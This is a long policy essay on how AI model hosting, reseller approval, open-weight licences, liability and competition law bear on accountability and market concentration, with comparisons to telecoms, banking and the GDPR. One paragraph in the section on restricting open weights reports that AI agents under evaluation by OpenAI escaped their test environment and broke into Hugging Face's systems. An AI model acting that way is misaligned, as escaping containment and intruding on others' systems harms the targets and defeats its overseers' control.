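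Federated deployment concerns only who runs a finished model, so it adds hosts but not developers. The word "federated" has other uses. In federated learning, many devices help train one model without handing over their data. Mastodon, a federated social network, consists of thousands of independent servers that exchange messages.

### What the hosts would have to agree on

Suppose 500 hosts run the model behind the clinic's chatbot. To join, each has to name its owners, show that it can protect the model from theft and give a contact who answers at night. Every host also records the same facts about each request, including the time, the customer and the exact version of the model. If the chatbot doubles a dose at one host, investigators can search the records of the other 499 for the same error.

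The hosts also need a shared list of suspended hosts, or a careless one could rejoin under a new name. Banks that process card payments have such a list, Mastercard's MATCH. A bank that drops a shop for fraud must add it to the list, which other banks check before they accept a new shop. An entry lasts five years, and usually only the bank that made it can remove it early. A shop listed by mistake may be unable to take cards, so suspended AI hosts should be able to appeal to someone other than their accuser.

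When the developer repairs a flaw, every host has to install the repair by a deadline. If 95% of 500 hosts do so within a day, 25 still run the flawed version, and an attacker needs only one of them. The developer could encrypt the model so that it runs only with a key that expires regularly, and renew the key only for hosts that have installed the repair.

Finally, the rules have to settle who pays when a host causes harm. A patient should not have to work out whether the clinic, the host or the developer was at fault before getting compensation. A common fund could pay the patient first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. It would also cover harm caused by hosts that have gone bankrupt. Since all hosts pay into the fund, each has a reason to object when the scheme admits a reckless one.

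### Contracts, public networks and open weights

Developers already contract with several clouds. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models. Because the hosts are large and few, this arrangement makes most of the common rules easy to enforce but adds little competition between hosts.

Supporters of publicly funded AI favour networks of public or cooperative hosts. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility offers models on computers contributed by partners in several countries, including Apertus, a model developed by Swiss public institutions. Gahntz recommends that European governments use their purchasing to support alternatives to the large technology companies. This could give such networks paying customers.

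Petals, a research project that started in 2022, let volunteers share the work of running one model. Each volunteer's computer ran a few of the model's layers and passed the result to the next computer. The project warned users not to send sensitive data through the public network, because other participants might be able to recover it or return false results. If such a network's output led to a patient getting the wrong dose, an investigator would have to identify which of perhaps dozens of anonymous volunteers had altered the calculation. Cooperative hosting therefore needs admission rules as much as commercial hosting does.

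The third form is an open-weight release, which needs no contract with hosts. It produces the most hosts and the weakest common rules. The developer can publish a repair, but hosts do not have to install it, and they can remove the safeguards.

In practice the forms overlap. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is an open-weight model. But Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run its 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, and that Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing agreements with American cloud companies. Databricks, a data and AI platform, offers Kimi models under terms that forbid customers from using them to build competing models.

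### Virtual mobile operators

A virtual mobile operator buys minutes and data wholesale from a company that owns a network, and sells them under its own name at its own prices. Virgin Mobile started this way in Britain in 1999. The EU has about ten virtual operators for every group that owns networks. European telecoms rules apply to virtual operators directly, so a customer with a complaint can go to the company that sent the bill.

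However, only a few companies still own the networks, and they can buy the companies that sell service on them. In 2021, Verizon bought TracFone, the largest American virtual operator, which had about 20 million customers. In 2024, T-Mobile bought the owner of Mint Mobile.

Regulators can make resellers more independent. In 2014 Telefónica wanted to merge its German network with a competitor's, which would reduce the number of networks in Germany from four to three. The European Commission agreed on condition that Telefónica sell up to 30% of the merged network's capacity to virtual operators. The buyer, now called 1&1, opened its own network in December 2023. Germany regained a fourth network, but only after nine years and because the Commission had forced the sale. An AI developer has no more reason than Telefónica had to help its resellers become competitors.

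### Sponsor banks and the failure of Synapse

In the United States, a finance app without a banking licence can offer accounts through a "sponsor bank", which holds the money under its own charter. Many sponsors are small, partly because banks with less than $10 billion in assets can charge higher fees on debit card payments and share that income with the app. This arrangement has let many new companies compete for customers without becoming banks.

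Synapse, a San Francisco company, connected about 100 such apps to banks. The banks held customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the records of how much belonged to each customer. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May it cut off one of the banks, Evolve, from its system, and Evolve froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to a total of $265 million.

The court's trustee, Jelena McWilliams, found that the banks held only about $180 million of the customers' money, which left $85 million missing. She later estimated the gap at between $65 million and $96 million. Evolve and Synapse blamed each other, and Synapse had no money left to pay for a full reconstruction of the records. The banks offered 13,725 customers of one app, Yotta, a total of $11.8 million for deposits of $64.9 million. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the loss, because it pays out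 when a bank fails and none of these banks had failed. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau settled with Synapse for a penalty of $1, which could let the bureau compensate victims from a fund of other companies' fines.

Every company in this chain was easy to identify, and federal agencies supervised the banks. The failure came from how records were divided among the companies. In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks with such pooled accounts track each customer's share and reconcile the figures every day.

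AI services split their records in a similar way. Many use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several models or hosts. If the clinic's router goes bankrupt and only the router had a record of where it sent each request, nobody can establish which host handled the request that led to the patient's double dose. A rule like the one for banks would require the router and the host to each record the request's number, time and model version, and to compare their records daily.

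### OpenAI's approval rule for resellers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require OpenAI's "prior review and approval" for any service that lets third parties use its models directly, such as one that resells access. This rule does not require approval for an app that only uses a model for its own features, so the clinic's router needs approval but its chatbot does not.

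Approved companies must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate their enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains that a user banned by one reseller should not be able to continue at another. These requirements amount to a private version of the admission terms and the shared list, although the list would contain users rather than hosts.

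The resale market does have problems. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study cited by Huxiu, compared unofficial resellers with the developers' own services. The resellers' performance was up to 47% worse, and they failed 46% of the tests that checked a model's identity. Some resellers charge only 5% to 30% of the official price because they use stolen accounts or split one subscription among many people. In another study Huxiu cites, researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free resellers. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 went after decoy passwords for Amazon's cloud, and one stole cryptocurrency.

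The rule also makes users easier to trace. B.ai, a reseller with more than two million users, advertises anonymous payment, and Huxiu expects that it will have to change its service radically or stop offering OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't need to know users' names, since a reseller can send a distinct code for each user. But OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software makers, warns that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a user blocked by mistake may have no remedy.

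OpenAI also benefits from these policies in ways that have little to do with safety. Resellers undercut its prices and make it easy for customers to switch to another developer's model. The same policies forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to help train a substitute, including by distillation, in which the new model learns from the old one's answers. OpenAI says it bans this because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That may well be true, but the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors.

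Large resellers may benefit too. Huxiu considers OpenRouter the best placed to get approval and suggests that the requirement could protect approved companies from new competitors. The policies set no criteria or deadline for approving a reseller. They offer an appeal against mistaken enforcement, but OpenAI decides it. OpenAI has been less strict in the past. According to its own record of changes, it stopped making app developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps at all.

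### Z.ai's review of the largest hosts

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on 25 August 2026 under a licence with an unusual condition. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the licence, which requires a company that sells access to models to pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates had more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai may "reasonably" determine what the review covers.

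The English version of the licence doesn't define "affiliates", though the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines. If a large technology company owns 30% of a small host, the host may not know whether it needs the review.

*GLM-5.3*, by the software company noze, points out that the condition exempts products with the model built into specific features, and services that only relay requests to other companies' hosts. Z.ai thus exempts the routers that OpenAI wants to approve.

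| Model | Who needs the developer's permission | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Any company that gives others direct access | Apps that use a model for their own features |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts in groups with over $10 billion in revenue | Smaller hosts, routers and ordinary apps |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Smaller hosts and people who run it for themselves |
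| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | Everybody |

Z.ai's condition is poorly targeted as a safety measure. The largest clouds reach the most customers, but they also have the largest security departments, and a host with $5 billion in revenue could knowingly serve criminals without any review. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. The condition makes more sense commercially. Z.ai itself sells access to GLM-5.3, so Amazon or Alibaba would be a competitor, and a review gives Z.ai bargaining power. Small hosts also benefit, because they can offer the model while larger competitors wait for review.

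Moonshot's condition for Kimi K3 affects far more hosts. Willison (2026) reports that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name, whereas K3's requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. The newsletter Interconnected gives the threshold as $20 million a year and calls it "comically low", since almost every cloud that resells models exceeds it. If hosts comply, Moonshot will have a nearly complete list of the companies that sell access to K3. No regulator has such a list, and one outside China may struggle to get Moonshot's. American developers have moved the other way. Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta have both adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone host a model.

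### How far open-weight models are behind

In August 2026, the best open-weight models were only a few points behind leading closed models on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests of economically useful work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, compared with 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

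In hacking, the gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading closed models depends on the skill. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% and 83.6% for the closed models. On a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% and 76.5%. Z.ai made most of these measurements itself, but a developer that wanted to flatter its model would probably not have published the exploitation scores.

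A safeguard that depends on controlling hosts protects against misuse of a given ability only until open-weight models gain that ability, unless their developers adopt the safeguard too.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that "steal" from American companies through distillation. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions, which much of the AI industry signed. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later. Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban. Masnick argues that Anthropic's preferred alternative would ban everything that makes these models good.

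The letter's main argument is that open weights let many organisations build, adapt and offer advanced models, which creates competition among developers, clouds, chips and applications. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Masnick adds that if America restricts these models, software makers elsewhere will build on Chinese ones anyway. Nvidia has a commercial interest because more hosts mean more buyers for its chips.

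The letter's supporters gained a good example that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI, a closed developer, was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Stack reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for help because government restrictions kept the company from using Anthropic's newest models. Hugging Face could defend itself partly because nobody could switch off its copy of GLM.

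Those who favour restrictions emphasise that a release is permanent. No one can suspend a host that has signed no agreement, make it keep logs or replace its flawed copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned in August that open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai took the danger seriously enough to have security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that financial interests easily explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to open models, but still accepts part of the safety argument. Safeguards on closed models can fail, but they still make a dangerous model harder to misuse than one whose weights are public.

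Evidence about the danger is mixed. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. This was reassuring about K3, but GLM-5.3 appeared a month later and scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for K3. An authority therefore has to assess each new release before its weights are public.

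A government could also regulate everyone who sells access to the weights, without restricting the weights themselves. This would cover most use of the largest models, because few people can run them. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 12 chips to load. Two servers with eight chips each would cost about $280,000 a year at $2 per chip per hour. Such a rule would not cover smaller models, because a service provider can run them without a host. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, takes up about 160 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of a high-end desktop computer.

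## The case for liability and competition law instead of licences and registers

Licences, registers, identity checks and hosting agreements all put duties on operators before anyone suffers harm. Sceptics expect the largest operators to write those duties, or at least to shape them so that small competitors find them harder to meet. They would rather let injured people sue, and let competition authorities stop large companies from shutting out small ones. An operator could then start without getting a licence or registering.

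Americans on the right and the left share this suspicion. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI rules because it created them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* blames lawmakers' lack of expertise, which leads them to ask the companies they mean to regulate for advice and end up with "guardrails that double as moats".

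### Who organises to obtain a rule

The theory behind this suspicion, usually called regulatory capture, owes most to the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains for the firms already there. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. American trucking companies needed a federal licence, and their number fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although they carried far more freight.

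Voters put up with this because each loses so little. By Stigler's figures, limits on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaigns. A politician who opposes the limits gains few votes and makes some determined enemies. Stigler also guessed that concentrated industries can spend more on lobbying, because each firm in them gets a larger share of the benefit. If an AI licence kept startups out, customers would pay slightly more for chatbots, and the startups that never opened could not lobby against the licence.

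Stigler's own evidence was mixed. When he tested whether large and urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He also found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that even a rule that makes people safer on balance can favour large firms, because they bear its costs more easily. This view fits AI better because it doesn't assume that anyone has bad motives.

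### Why a large company may welcome a cost

A large company might even ask for a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that this can be profitable if the rule costs its rivals more, because their higher costs push up the market price. Selling below cost, the older way to hurt rivals, loses money at first, especially for the firm with the most sales, whereas raising rivals' costs pays at once, even if no rival goes bankrupt.

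Their model has one dominant firm, with a market share σ, and many small rivals. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of serving one more customer by ΔMC. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε% and the small rivals increase their supply by η%. The dominant firm profits if Δp is greater than the increase in its own average cost.

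Imagine a chatbot company with 60% of the market, an ε of 0.5 and an η of 2. A new rule requires companies to monitor conversations for signs of danger. This costs the small companies $1 per customer per month, but the large one has automated the work and pays 20 cents. The price rises by 62 cents, so the large company gains 42 cents per customer. If customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as an open-weight model on their own computers, ε might be 5. The price then rises by only 14 cents, and the large company loses 6 cents per customer. A company that hoped to profit from such a rule would therefore want it to cover open-weight models too.

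The large company also loses if the rule exempts its small rivals, as New York's register and the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties do, since ΔMC is then zero. But a developer's most important rivals may be as large as it is. A developer that already has a big safety department could still gain from a rule that is expensive for an equally large competitor.

### What AI developers have lobbied for

The clearest example for sceptics of licensing is Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes lobbying for licences as regulatory capture and warns that licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. However, the capability threshold Altman proposed would have exempted most small firms but not OpenAI. OpenAI had lobbied for lighter duties in Europe, arguing in 2022 that a general-purpose model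 should not count as high-risk in itself.

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, its transparency law for frontier developers, which Anthropic had endorsed. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if the state implements it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A preference for one national rule over fifty state rules is weak evidence of capture, because a startup with customers in every state would also benefit from a single rule.

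By 2026, industry money was supporting opposite sides of the fight over AI regulation. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours regulation. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million trying to get Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, into Congress. Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked Bores, who lost the primary. Stigler's theory does little to explain an industry whose leading firms disagree, but a company that wants to raise a particular rival's costs should expect that rival to resist.

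Some positions are hard to fit into either theory. In California, technology trade associations opposed a 2026 bill on AI auditors that AI safety groups supported, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Yet Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two auditing bills the governor signed in September. SB 813, one of the two, does not require companies to hire an auditor, so it can hardly keep anyone out of the market. OpenAI announced its support only hours before the signing, too late to affect the outcome much.

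Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how a leaked draft put the company on the defensive in October. On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception for a public letter in which Anthropic's chief executive asked for federal rules on all frontier developers. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may just want to block new competitors. They may also be sincerely worried, and outsiders cannot easily tell. Lawmakers would do better to work out who would bear the cost of each proposed rule.

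Groups outside the AI industry also have reasons to lobby. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that technology firms have seldom asked for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is at least as worried that lawyers, doctors and teachers would use a central AI regulator to protect their own jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Stigler describes how railways used regulation to limit competition from trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

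### Suing after the harm

Most lawsuits over injuries rely on one of two rules. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the operator must pay for the harm however careful it was, though in most product cases the injured person must still prove that a defect caused the injury.

Either strict liability or negligence can make an operator careful without a permit or an inspector. Suppose a clinic's chatbot causes $100,000 of harm in an average year, and a nurse who checked its dosing answers would cost $30,000 and cut the harm to $10,000. Under strict liability, hiring the nurse saves the clinic $90,000 in damages. Under negligence, a court would probably find the clinic careless if it didn't hire the nurse. A lawsuit can also force a company to explain what happened, because the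 court can order it to hand over its test results and internal messages.

Negligence law already applies to AI in California, whose civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether they had been careless, and other developers learned little about what the law requires of them.

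Ball points out that most injury cases end this way or in dismissal. He cites estimates that victims get only about half of what defendants pay, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme that compensates vaccine injuries without an ordinary lawsuit delivers about 85% to victims. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if the startup was to blame.

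Ball would not make developers pay when customers misuse their models, just as a telephone company doesn't pay for frauds committed by phone. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer can train its model to refuse a request for help with fraud, while a telephone company carries whatever its customers say. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed a draft bill in October 2026 to make developers easier to sue.

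### What competition law can do

Competition authorities can act when a dominant company excludes its rivals, and they can block mergers. According to Corrigan, the American government's monopoly suit against AT&T ended in a 1956 settlement that required the company to license more than 7,800 patents to other companies for free and stay out of industries other than telecoms. Inventions that built on its patents in other fields increased by 15%, and small and medium-sized firms accounted for much of the growth. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had held back the answering machine because it might hurt the telephone business.

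A court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and in 2025 it barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. The case had taken almost five years. Merger control is faster because the companies have to wait for approval. Nvidia gave up its plan to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022, two months after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it.

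Competition lets customers leave a bad operator, but they have no reason to leave unless they notice it is bad. A patient cannot tell which symptom checker misses the most heart attacks. Competition also does not protect people who were never customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a careless developer's model made possible.

Competition law may hinder safety. Anthropic wants a lawful way for developers to coordinate how quickly they release powerful models. Such an agreement might slow a dangerous race, but competitors that agree to delay their products are also acting like a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". A government could approve and supervise a narrow agreement about dangerous models, but it would then be regulating AI developers after all.

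### Opt-in oversight by private bodies

Dean Ball proposes a market in regulation as an alternative to both lawsuits and a central regulator. A government commission would license several private bodies that are competent and independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards, and a developer could choose a body, pass its yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that others caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers could also opt out and remain open to such lawsuits.

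Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient body, and bodies funded by fees would be tempted to become lenient. To guard against this, Ball would have the commission audit the bodies. A body that negligently overlooked a developer's failures would lose its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless ones.

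The threat weakens if most of the industry uses the same body, because the commission may not dare to strip every major developer of protection at once. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. The American government recognised certain agencies, and banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, yet the government never withdrew recognition from any of the three largest.

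California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, which hoped to become one of the private bodies and where Ball was a fellow. The first version went further than Ball's proposal by protecting everyone who used a certified system unless they did harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious faults. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had been careful, which a victim could rebut with evidence.

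The bill stalled in 2025, and the version that became law in September 2026 contains no protection from lawsuits, so developers have less reason to volunteer than Ball intended. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising auditors. Developers may pay their auditors, and although the payment must not depend on the result, an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

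### Harms that lawsuits miss

A patient who gets a double dose can sue the clinic named on the website, but someone harmed by a companion chatbot may find only a shell company. American courts often let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and then order a host or payment company to identify the defendant. Sceptics can argue that this is better than a register because it exposes only operators that somebody has accused. But it works only if the host or payment company checked its customer's identity, so the sceptics may need the checks they hoped to avoid.

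The law could also let the victim recover full damages from any company that shares the blame, and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This helps when the seller has vanished or has no money. However, a developer that might have to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to drop small customers it doesn't know well, which would make the market for services more concentrated.

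Small harms to many people may never reach a court. If a hiring system wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants and costs each of them $50, the total loss is $5 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $50. A class action lets one lawyer represent them all, and a state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but only if someone discovers the error. Operators become less careful when few victims sue. If only one in ten of the clinic's injured patients sued, the nurse would still cost the clinic $30,000 but save it only $9,000 in damages.

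No developer could pay the damages if its AI caused a pandemic. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where a developer came close to causing a catastrophe, so that it pays for the risk in advance. He would also consider making developers buy insurance. But if a developer may not operate without insurance, an insurer that turns it down has in effect refused it a licence, without the published criteria and right of appeal that an open licensing system would offer.

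Lawsuits can also raise rivals' costs. If defending a case through trial costs $1 million, that is 10% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Sceptics of this argument reply that most small companies never face such a case, while every company has to comply with a licensing rule. If one small company in a hundred is sued each year, the average cost is $10,000 per company per year, which may well be less than the cost of a licence application. A company that is sued could still go bankrupt unless it has insurance, and insurers need to be able to predict the risk. According to Ball, liability had become so unpredictable by the 1980s that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford cover, and some could not get it at all.

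## Do compliance costs push small operators out?

Whether accountability rules favour large firms depends heavily on how much of the cost is fixed, meaning the same for every firm. If a duty costs F dollars plus a share v of revenue, a firm with revenue R spends this share of its revenue on it:

F/R + v

Suppose an AI operator has to test its system, keep logs and pay for a yearly audit, at a cost of $2 million plus 0.1% of revenue.

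| Yearly revenue | Cost of the duty | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.01 million | 20.1% |
| $100 million | $2.1 million | 2.1% |
| $1 billion | $3 million | 0.3% |
| $10 billion | $12 million | 0.12% |

Few firms earn a profit of 20% of revenue, so the smallest one would probably close, while the largest would hardly be affected. If the fixed part, F, were $20,000 instead of $2 million, the smallest firm would pay only 0.3% of its revenue. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of licensing is therefore about the size of F.

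The formula leaves out indirect costs. A startup that spends $500,000 a month and waits six months for approval loses $3 million, more than the duty costs. A firm may also abandon a product because its lawyers cannot tell whether it is legal, or lose a supplier that fears being punished for the firm's mistakes. Economists have studied all these effects in industries regulated longer than AI.

### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

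The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The GDPR affected websites because they rely on outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and social media buttons, and these suppliers often track visitors.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018. Their software repeatedly visited each site as a simulated user in France and recorded which suppliers the site contacted. The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the GDPR and about two fewer one week after the GDPR deadline, a drop of roughly 15%.

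The websites mostly dropped small suppliers. The concentration index for the whole market, based on how many sites each supplier reached, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. It remained low because each site uses many suppliers, but it was already high in some categories, such as visitor statistics, where it rose from 4,116 to 4,355. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%.

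By the end of 2018 both the number of suppliers and the overall index were back at their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The harm to small suppliers may have lasted longer than this recovery suggests. Johnson and colleagues point out that the use of suppliers had been growing before the GDPR and might have grown further without it. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none to websites over tracking until the end of 2020. Many sites kept loading trackers before visitors had agreed to them. Small suppliers may have recovered partly because websites stopped worrying about the law. If so, a well-enforced AI law could do small suppliers more lasting harm.

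The use of suppliers that help websites comply with privacy law more than doubled. The market for these suppliers also became much more concentrated, with the concentration index rising from 3,825 to 5,985. The market for AI auditors could grow and concentrate in the same way if a law requires every operator to hire one.

### Apps that disappeared

The GDPR may have had a larger effect on apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. There were 2.8 million apps available at the end of 2017, and the number fell by almost a million within a year. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

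Most of the apps that left had few users, so losing them probably did the public little harm. The apps that never appeared are a bigger concern. Developers decide whether to build an app by estimating its future revenue, and because those estimates may be far off, higher costs can deter apps that would have succeeded. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting the value of better privacy.

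They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. When asked about the difficulties of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% not knowing the details of the law. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Developers that had gone out of business could not answer, so the true effect may have been larger.

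The study's main weakness is that it has no good comparison group, because the GDPR covers developers anywhere in the world who have users in the EU. The number of new apps fell in Apple's store too, which suggests that Google's policies alone did not cause the decline. But both companies tightened their rules in these years. Apple started rejecting apps made from commercial templates, and Google required new apps to support recent versions of Android. These changes may explain some of the decline. The study also counts apps rather than companies, so it cannot show whether the market became more concentrated.

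### What compliance costs small banks

Banks are among the few companies that regularly report what they spend on compliance. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, analysed a survey of 469 American banks. In 2014, banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their expenses other than interest. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

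If the formula at the start of this section holds for expenses instead of revenue, these two averages imply that compliance costs a bank roughly $113,000 a year plus 2.7% of its expenses. The fixed part is about the cost of one or two employees, even though banking is one of the most heavily regulated industries. That is a real burden for a bank with a staff of fifteen, but it is far less than $2 million.

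The economists compared supervisors' confidential ratings of the banks' management and found no evidence that large banks spent relatively little because they complied less carefully. But they warn that the results would be biased if small banks had an incentive to exaggerate their costs. A follow-up covering 2014 to 2016 found a smaller gap, with nearly 10% at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest, according to *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which runs the survey.

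Its chief economist, Siems (2025), examined ten years of these surveys in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, comparing the smallest quarter of responding banks with the largest quarter. In every year, the small banks attributed a larger share of their spending on staff, data processing, auditing and consultants to compliance. The gap was widest for consultants. Small banks attributed 49% to 64% of this spending to compliance, depending on the year, and large banks 19% to 30%. Legal costs were the exception, with a statistically significant difference in only one of the ten years.

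Small banks often hire compliance consultants because they don't have enough work to keep a specialist busy all year. Small AI operators will be in the same position, though they may be able to do more of the paperwork with AI. A regulator could also reduce compliance costs by publishing document templates and free testing software.

### Why so few new banks open

Higher compliance costs do not prove that regulation drives small banks out. Siems counts 5,338 commercial banks in the United States in 2015 and 3,914 in 2024, and suggests that compliance costs may have accelerated the decline. But the number of banks has been falling since the 1980s, when states began to let out-of-state banks buy local ones. Siems does not test how much of the decline is due to regulation.

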